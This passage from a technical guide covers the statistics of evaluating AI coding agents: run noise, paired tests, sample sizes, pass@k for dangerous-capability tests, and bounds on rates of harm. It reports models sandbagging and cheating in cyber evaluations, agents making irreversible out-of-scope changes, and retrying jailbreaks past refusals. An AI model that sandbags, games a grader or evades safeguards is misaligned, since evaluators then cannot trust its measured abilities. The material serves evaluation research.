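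Estimating run noise from the rows is also much more precise than estimating it from the overall scores of a few runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the rows. For an agent like Devstral-2, the rows from three runs of 500 tasks give the run-to-run standard deviation to within about 10%, while the three overall scores leave it uncertain by a factor of several.

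The row estimate assumes that each task's result varies independently, so it is too low if, for example, a service failure affects many tasks in the same run.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford *B* runs in total. Then *N* = *B*/*K*, and the formula becomes

variance of the score = (*KD* + *R*) / *B*

This is smallest when *K* is 1, so an evaluator who wants the most precise estimate of general performance should run each task once and spend the whole budget on different tasks. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for an agent like Devstral-2:

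| Total runs | 500 tasks, repeated | A new task for every run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.01 | 1.52 |
| 2,500 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 1.88 | 0.68 |

But new tasks may cost far more than new runs, because people have to write and screen them. If creating a task costs as much as *c* runs, running every task a second time is worthwhile once *c* exceeds 2*D*/*R*, which is about 6 for this agent. Evaluators who use an existing benchmark don't pay to create tasks, so they should normally run all of its tasks before repeating any.

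Some evaluators try to save money by using only part of a benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to find how many tasks are needed to match the full benchmark's conclusions about which agent is better. A random 15% was enough for AppWorld and 25% for τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks, but 35% of its tasks were enough to tell whether one agent led by at least 10 points.

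Repeated runs are still the right choice in some situations. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks an agent handles reliably, or who needs pass^k, has to run each task several times. Repeats also work well when the two agents are very similar, as the next part shows. If only a fixed set of tasks matters, more runs are the only way to improve the estimate once each task has been run once.

When the set of problems is fixed, repeating only some of them can be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the average result of 4,400 recorded answers, five to each of 880 programming problems, by checking one answer to every problem and a second answer to 220 problems chosen at random. If the two answers to a problem usually get the same result, the unchecked ones probably do too, so the interval around the estimate can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model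 configurations, the intervals were narrower than those from checking 1,100 answers picked entirely at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

The method's advantage mostly disappeared on records of agents, where each unit could include up to two attempts. The method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. The formula for *R* doesn't require this refinement, so evaluators of coding agents lose little by using the simpler method.

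### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually find many of the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task, which removes the difficulty they share. This is a paired comparison. The variance of the difference between two agents, A and B, is

(*ω*² + *R*_A/*K* + *R*_B/*K*) / *N*

where *ω*² is the variance across tasks of the gap between their success rates. If A's success rate is always 5 points above B's, *ω*² is zero, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

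With one run per agent, the calculation needs only the tasks on which the agents got different results. If *b* is the number that only B solved and *a* the number that only A solved, then

*z* = (*b* − *a*) / √(*a* + *b*)

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning two equally good agents would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. This is McNemar's test, published in 1947.

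Suppose B solves 15 more tasks than A out of 500, a lead of 3 points. If B solved 40 tasks that A failed, and A solved 25 that B failed, *z* is 1.86 and the lead is not significant. If those numbers were 25 and 10, *z* would be 2.54 and the lead would be significant. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks would give a *z* of about 1 in both cases. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the overall scores alone, so evaluators should publish the result for every task.

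Two runs of Devstral-2 would differ on about 60 tasks, almost as many as the 65 on which A and B differed in the first case.

Wang calculated how much pairing and repeated runs help on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published with Codex. The figures are for a model that solves half of the problems and a typical rival:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
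|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only a little, because each removes a different kind of noise. Using both reduces the smallest difference that is statistically significant to between a fifth and a third of its original size.

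Pairing helps more when the agents are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. With unpaired results the difference was meaningless, and with paired results from one run *z* was 1.7. Averaging each method's results over five successive versions of its model raised *z* to 3.5. In this comparison, the standard error from task sampling was about a sixth of that from run noise.

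New tasks would still have been slightly better than repeats. In such a case, running the same tasks ten times would leave the standard error only about 11% higher than running ten times as many tasks once. A developer who has changed one line of an agent's instructions can therefore get most of the benefit of adding tasks by rerunning the existing ones.

When others publish results without details, Wang's rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, is that the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, that is 2.15 points, so a one-run lead of less than about 4 points is not significant. The rule works well for agents with similar scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but it overstates the noise in comparisons between two versions of the same agent.

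Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over runs. In an example by Miller, success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its success rate on that question was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Run noise disappears, but *D* triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one run is unchanged, and more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang similarly found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, a lower temperature changed the balance between the two kinds of noise but not their total.

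A comparison is paired only if both agents face the same task. Jarmak had to abandon one paired design because the harness altered the code before showing it to one agent but not the other, although the tasks had the same names. Differences in memory limits between the agents' machines cause the same problem.

Pairing also doesn't correct for anything that affects a whole run. If agent A's only run happened while its model's service was failing, the test may show a significant difference that has nothing to do with the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which comparing single scores from two identical systems produced significant differences up to 26% of the time. Evaluators need at least two or three runs on different days to notice such effects.

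### How many runs to plan

An evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose each agent runs the whole benchmark *n* times, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of *σ* between runs. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*).

The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of success, which is the usual target, the true difference *δ* has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

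*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) *σ*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula with the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations from their experiments. The table gives the number of runs that each agent needs:

| True gain | *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
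| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Telling apart two agents that differ by one point would take 36,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks in the middle case. The formula also assumes that *σ* is known exactly. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few scores, each agent needs about one more run than the table shows.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for their 12 configurations, and 11 passed. With ten runs each, the test would detect only large departures from a bell curve. However, each score is a sum of hundreds of pass-or-fail results, and such sums usually come close to a bell curve.

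With too few runs, an evaluator can miss real gains and will overestimate the small ones that reach significance. Suppose an agent is truly one point better than another, *σ* is 1.5 points, and the evaluator runs each agent three times. The measured lead is significant only if it exceeds 2.4 points, which happens about 13% of the time. Every significant result in the better agent's favor therefore overstates the gain by a factor of at least 2.4. A developer who tests many small changes this way will adopt some that work but expect far too much from them.

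These run counts leave out task-sampling noise, because *σ* measures only how scores vary on the same 500 tasks. For Devstral-2, with a *σ* of 1.1 points, the formula gives 19 runs per agent to detect a one-point gain. If its rival has a similar spread of success rates across tasks, and the two agents' rates correlate at 0.9, task sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.83 points. After 19 runs each, the total standard error is 0.90 points, so chance could easily produce a one-point lead on a new set of tasks. Even with unlimited runs, reliably detecting a one-point gain would take about 2,700 tasks.

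Miller gives a formula that covers both kinds of noise:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*ω*² + *R*_A/*K* + *R*_B/*K*) / *δ*²

The sample-size formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest difference that a given test will detect 80% of the time. Miller applies it to 198 questions with evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and reports that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This example mistakenly uses 1/9 for *ω*² where its assumptions give 1/12, so the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same mistake affects the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, because the example behind it needs 727 questions, not 969.

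### Comparing agents on a single task

A team choosing an agent for one particular job can't average over other tasks, so run noise can be very large compared with the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often this leads to the wrong choice on their flight-delay task. They took three runs from each of two agents that used the same model, compared the averages, and repeated this for every possible selection from their 52 runs. The agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the pair, where a coin toss would give 50%.

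They estimate the number of runs needed per agent as 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)², which is the earlier formula with 2(1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up:

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model, averaged over three harnesses | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst harness with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

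Even their 52 runs per agent were too few to detect the smallest of these gaps reliably. The counts are also somewhat low, because the researchers picked the widest gap in each group after seeing the results, and that gap is probably partly due to luck. They recommend planning instead for the smallest difference that would change the decision.

Detecting a gap of 0.0039 may not be worth 226 runs. The agents improved the original program by about 0.028 on average, so a team that picked the worse harness would lose about a seventh of that improvement. If the agents cost about the same, the team could reasonably choose either.

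The results also show that a comparison of harnesses may not carry over to another model. Switching to the larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0152 in pi, but only by 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. OpenCode had the highest average with GLM-5.3 Flash, and pi had the highest with the larger model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern after the runs, and pi's advantage was no longer clear on flights from a later year, so the pattern needs a separate test. Until then, comparing complete agents is safer than choosing the best model and the best harness separately.

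### Small benchmarks and related tasks

The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these error bars work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but estimate uncertainty poorly for those with fewer than a few hundred. Many agent benchmarks are that small, including Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks.

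McNemar's formula is an approximation, and it can overstate the evidence that one agent is better when the two differ on only a few tasks. An exact calculation avoids this problem. Suppose agents A and B get different results on seven tasks, and B wins six of them. The formula gives a *z* of 1.89, which corresponds to a 6% probability of a split at least this uneven if the agents are equally good. The exact probability is the chance that seven coin tosses split at least as unevenly as six to one, which is 12.5%.

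Error bars can also be too narrow when tasks are related. An agent that understands one project well will probably do well on many of that project's bugs, so ten tasks from one project measure its general ability less precisely than ten tasks from ten projects. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between tasks in the same group to the variance. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

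SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, too few for this correction to work reliably. Evaluators can at least check whether one agent leads in most projects or its lead comes from just one.

A hierarchical model handles such groups by giving each level its own variance. The framework by Milletarì and Kundu has three levels. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a shop's computer systems; an instance is one task within it; and a sample is one run of that task. Within a scenario, their variance formula is the same as Miller's. To generalize to new scenarios, an evaluator also has to account for differences between scenarios, and only testing more scenarios can reduce how much those differences add to the variance of the estimate.

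The same applies to software projects. Suppose an agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points between projects, and a benchmark takes equally many tasks from 12 of them. The choice of projects alone then gives the score a standard error of 2.9 points. This is more than the 2.15 points calculated for Devstral-2 from all sources when tasks are assumed to be independent. Adding tasks from the same 12 projects would not reduce the error due to the choice of projects.

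Averages over scenarios can also hide differences that matter to a user. Milletarì and Kundu cite Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks on which no model was best in every scenario. In another example they give, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If users bring the first task three times as often as the second, the agent's overall success rate is 35%, not the 50% that a simple average gives. Someone who knows what work an agent will get should weight each task's result by how often the task will come up.

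### Cheaper tests during development

Developers change an agent's instructions and tools too often to run hundreds of tasks after every change. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to pick a small set of tasks that are informative even when the agent attempts each one only once.

The method starts from published results with repeated runs. Conn used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks (not the model DeepSWE-preview). Its published data cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, normally with four runs per task. For each task, the program picks one run at random for every combination and calculates how well these results correlate with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks highly only if almost every random selection of runs correlates well with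 the full scores.

Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a fifth percentile of at least 0.50, and only two exceeded 0.70. These figures use partial credit, the share of new tests that the code passes. With pass-or-fail results, only 11 tasks reached 0.50.

DeltaSelect then goes down the ranking and takes every task that still fits the budget. It fits a straight line to the published results to convert each task's partial credit into an estimate of the full benchmark score, and gives more weight to tasks with smaller errors. The tasks and the scoring stay fixed from then on.

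Conn used it to revise the instructions of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The 13 evaluations cost $27.86 altogether. The final version cost $1.75 per evaluation, down from $4.18, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.008). Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a gain of this size could easily be luck (*p* = 0.326).

The chosen tasks are those on which strong and weak models get different results. A change to an agent's instructions may affect other tasks instead, and the test could miss it. A developer who revises an agent 13 times against the same few tasks may also overfit the agent to them. Conn does not claim that the results carry over to unseen tasks, and presents the method as an addition to full benchmarks. The developer also has to run the unmodified agent in their own harness first, because an agent that already solves all the selected tasks there has no room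 to improve on them.

### The bias from picking the best result

The best of several runs scores above the agent's average even when the runs differ only by chance. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs adds an average of 2.3 points. This gain looks like a real improvement when the rival agent's score comes from a single run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls such a result the "luckiest draw".

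Choosing among versions of an agent has the same effect and is harder to avoid. If a developer tests 13 equally good versions once each, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.5 points better than the average. To correct for this, the developer can run the chosen version and the original again and estimate the gain from the new runs alone.

The top score may also be invalid, so anyone who publishes a best run should inspect it first. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten runs broke the task's rules, for example by training the program on data meant only for checking it, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Leaving out all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the agents' averages.

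### A procedure for comparing two agents

1. Before running anything, write down the smallest gain that would change the decision. If the new agent costs more, this is the gain that would justify the extra cost.
2. Decide whether the conclusion should apply only to the tasks in the test or also to others like them. If it is only these tasks, leave *ω*² out of the calculations below.
3. Fix the versions and settings of both agents, start each task from the same state for both, and alternate their runs over several days.
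4. Run each agent three times on every task, or on a random sample if that is too expensive. Estimate *R* for each agent from the rows of the grid. Estimate *ω*² as the variance of the differences between the agents' row averages, minus (*R*_A + *R*_B)/3.
5. Calculate the smallest difference that the full test can detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 × √((*ω*² + *R*_A/*K* + *R*_B/*K*)/*N*). For two agents like Devstral-2 with success rates that correlate at 0.9, 500 tasks give 4.9 points with one run each and 3.4 with three. No number of runs brings it below 2.3. If the gain from step 1 is smaller than that, find more tasks or ask a narrower question.
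6. Complete all the planned runs. Stopping as soon as one agent has a significant lead produces many more false alarms than the nominal 5%.
7. Average each agent's results on each task, subtract, and calculate the mean difference and its 95% interval from these per-task differences. If only these tasks matter, use just the run noise for the interval. With few tasks, use an exact test, and check whether a single project or task accounts for the lead.
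8. Compare the interval with the gain from step 1. If the whole interval lies above it, switch to the new agent. If the whole interval lies below it, keep the old one, even if the difference is significant. If the interval includes it, the test has not settled the matter, and the evaluator should say so and publish the results for every run.

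## Testing whether a model can do something dangerous

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that built the simulation, wanted to know whether a model could complete the attack at all, and one genuine success was enough to show that it could. A company choosing an agent for everyday work would probably reject one that fails 70% of the time.

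The argument for judging dangerous abilities by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, assumes that someone misusing a model can try again after a failure, loses little by failing, and can tell when an attempt has worked. If so, the model's average success rate matters less to them than whether it succeeds within the number of attempts they can make. An average over many tasks can be even more misleading, because a model with a 2% average success rate on 50 attack tasks may solve one of them every time.

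The word "can" needs some limit, because a program typing at random would eventually write anything. In practice, an ability matters if the model succeeds often enough that someone with a realistic amount of time and money could get a success.

### How few runs hide an ability

If a model has a 0.05 chance of completing a task, ten runs will all fail 60% of the time. The table shows the chance of seeing no success at all, and the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

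| Success rate | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 299 |

An evaluator who stops after ten failures may therefore report that a model lacks an ability that a misuser with 100 attempts would almost certainly find. The evaluator should base the number of attempts, *k*, on how many a misuser could make. If running that many is too expensive, recording how far each failed run got helps. A model that repeatedly completes 30 of an attack's 32 steps is much closer to success than one that always stops at the fifth.

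More runs also give the grader more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs, 100 failed runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. This matters in practice because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the trajectory of a success before counting it, especially when it is the only one.

### Repeated runs on AISI's cyber ranges

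A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three, though an earlier report by gentic.news gave two. Ten attempts were plenty to show that each model could complete the range, but not that the later Mythos version is better, because two equally capable versions would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time.

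In December AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
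| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. This is why AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) refers to success in "every completed run".

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k hardly matters when results are this consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate on this range above 78% with 95% confidence. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, a small expense compared with the five months it took to design, build and secure the range.

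The success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. To find out how much the error helped, AISI would have to correct it and run the models again.

The time allowed for each run matters as much as the number of runs. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed under a 40-hour limit, and an evaluator who counted only successes might have thought the model unreliable. AISI has found more generally that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Evaluators should therefore report the budget for each run along with *k*.

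AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that continues running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can do each task could stop a task at its first verified success and use the rest of the budget on tasks without one. But the results could not then be used as simple success rates. If a model's true rate is 0.1, dividing one success by the number of runs it took gives 0.26 on average.

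### When a misuser can't simply retry

Attacks on live systems are the clearest case in which failure may be costly, because a failed attempt can alert the defender. Suppose each failure has a probability *d* of being noticed, and the defender then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

An attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts and has no risk of detection eventually succeeds by continuing to try. If the defender notices one failed attempt in ten, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed drops to 34%, and if the defender notices half of the failures, it drops to 10%. Pass@k without a correction for detection could greatly exaggerate the danger to a well-monitored network.

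Current models seem relatively weak at avoiding detection. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on both network attack simulation and vulnerability research challenges, but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. These scores can't be used directly as values of *d* because they come from separate challenges. AISI's result doesn't help estimate *d* either, because nobody was defending the network.

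An attacker who doesn't care which organization they break into can still retry by moving to another one. A 10% chance of success against each of ten defenders gives a 65% chance of at least one success, if the defenders don't warn each other. An attacker can also retry safely when the defender can't see the work.

People who use a model through its developer's service have to get past its refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request to Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has tried to make retries less useful by having its safeguards consider earlier conversations and by applying stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.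 A single-request refusal rate doesn't measure how well these measures work, so evaluators need to test whole series of attempts from one account. These account-level protections don't apply to a model that people can download and run themselves.

The misuser also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. This is usually easy with a break-in, but someone with 20 sets of laboratory instructions, of which one is correct, may have to carry out many experiments to find it, and without the necessary expertise might never find it. For a task like this, pass@20 overstates what the person gains, and pass@1 may be closer to the truth.

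### Attempts and thresholds in safety decisions

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in two ways. It must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The first criterion requires the model to succeed against many systems, but neither sets a success rate or a number of attempts.

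Any test of such a definition has to specify how many runs to make and how many must succeed, and these choices affect how strict the test is. If a company counted at least one success in ten runs as proof of an ability, the test would detect the ability only about half the time in a model with a success rate of 0.07. With 100 runs, it would detect it almost every time. A developer that lowers *k*, the number of runs, from one model to the next has relaxed its threshold, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

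OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, since failed runs are much weaker evidence of inability than a verified success is of ability. Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but AISI later saw it break into a hardened network in 11 out of 11 runs. The targets differed and AISI's setup error may have helped the model, but Irregular's negative finding doesn't invalidate AISI's successes. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the Critical level.

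Some judgments depend on too few tasks for a success rate to be informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, includes conclusions from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. More runs of the same task would have strengthened the first conclusion but added little to the second, which concerns a much wider range of work.

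### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's best-known measure, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long successful attempts take. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works.

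Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve has the form

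chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.8, and the same curve puts its 20% horizon at 12.5 hours. For a misuser who can retry, this longer figure may be the relevant one, since five independent attempts at a 20% chance give a 67% chance of success.

Retries help less than this suggests, because the curve averages over tasks that differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts therefore solved about two-thirds of these tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would have solved 98%. More attempts might have solved a few of the unsolved tasks.

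The 80% horizon is more useful for judging what an agent could do without supervision. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends it for deciding how much work to hand over without review. It is also more useful for judging dangerous projects with many steps, because an agent with a 50% chance of success at each step completes ten in a row only 0.1% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent with an 80% chance. But if someone can check each step and try it up to four times, an agent with a 50% chance per attempt finishes all ten steps 52% of the time, so a short 80% horizon is reassuring only if mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

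METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it. Even the 50% horizons are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizons also depend on how long the tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

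The 80% horizon can also exaggerate small improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An agent whose 80% horizon falls in this range, as GPT-5's did, could therefore appear to have made a large jump when it had improved only slightly.

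Critics also doubt that the horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform on internal company tasks. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and METR's own measurements reach about that length only at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, which is about 25 times OpenAI's figure.

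A gap of that size matters a lot to an employer, who needs help with whatever work comes up. It is less reassuring about misuse, because someone misusing the model can choose targets and tasks that suit it.

Rare successes should also be taken seriously because models are improving quickly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If GPT-5's curve also describes newer models, a task that today's best model completes 5% of the time will be completed about 26% of the time by the best model a year later.

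### When every run fails

When a leading model fails a task in all of many runs, the task may be broken, and a broken test of a dangerous ability makes the model look safe. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes the graders. The builders of a range like Zero Energy can't do this in the same way, because they planted no route to follow. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have told from the failures alone whether the model was too weak or the network was impossible to break into. The two Astra models' successes showed that the network can be broken into, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about that model's ability.

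Even on a sound task, a model may fail because it refuses or because it sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. Switching off the safeguards prevents many refusals. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, and extra runs help little if the model sandbags in all of them. AISI has tested ten detection methods in an exercise where one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models.

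## Estimating how often an agent does harm

A test for a dangerous ability can stop at the first genuine success. But someone who wants to let an agent work unattended needs to know how often it will do harm, which may be only once in a thousand runs. Variation between runs is a risk here because harmless runs don't undo the damage from a harmful one, for example when the agent deletes the wrong records.

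### What a clean test rules out

If an agent does harm in a share *p* of its runs, a single run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

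This is the 95% upper bound. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Harmful runs in the next 1,000 at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 950 |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 451 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 30 |
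| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the rate of harm, not an estimate of it, so the true rate may be far lower. But a single run without harm provides almost no evidence about the next thousand. If any runs in the test are harmful, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 for one harmful run, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One harmful run in 300 therefore gives an upper bound of 1.6%.

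Small rates of harm matter when many people use an agent. A rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 harmful runs in a million, yet a test of 300 runs would show no harm 97% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 runs without harm. Showing that a repair works takes even more runs. An evaluator needs about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has halved a rate of 1 in 1,000.

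An evaluator can also estimate how long a clean record is likely to last. With the flat prior that Hariri and colleagues describe, the chance that the next *m* runs are all clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of 1,000 more clean runs is therefore 0.2% after a single clean run and 50% after 1,000. Someone with good reason to expect a safe agent would start from a different prior and get higher figures.

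### Damage in some runs but not in all

If an agent always did harm on the same tasks, a tester could find them by running each task once. Khurdi tested whether harm is this consistent by running nine models on 20 tasks in simulated databases for customer service and IT support, for a total of 2,128 runs. The agents did enterprise work rather than coding, but they could change live records, much as a coding agent can change files.

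Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. When the agent finished, a program scored the run without using a language model, by comparing the whole database with its starting state. It recorded damage only if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of the task, so a wrong but authorized change counted as a failed task and not as damage.

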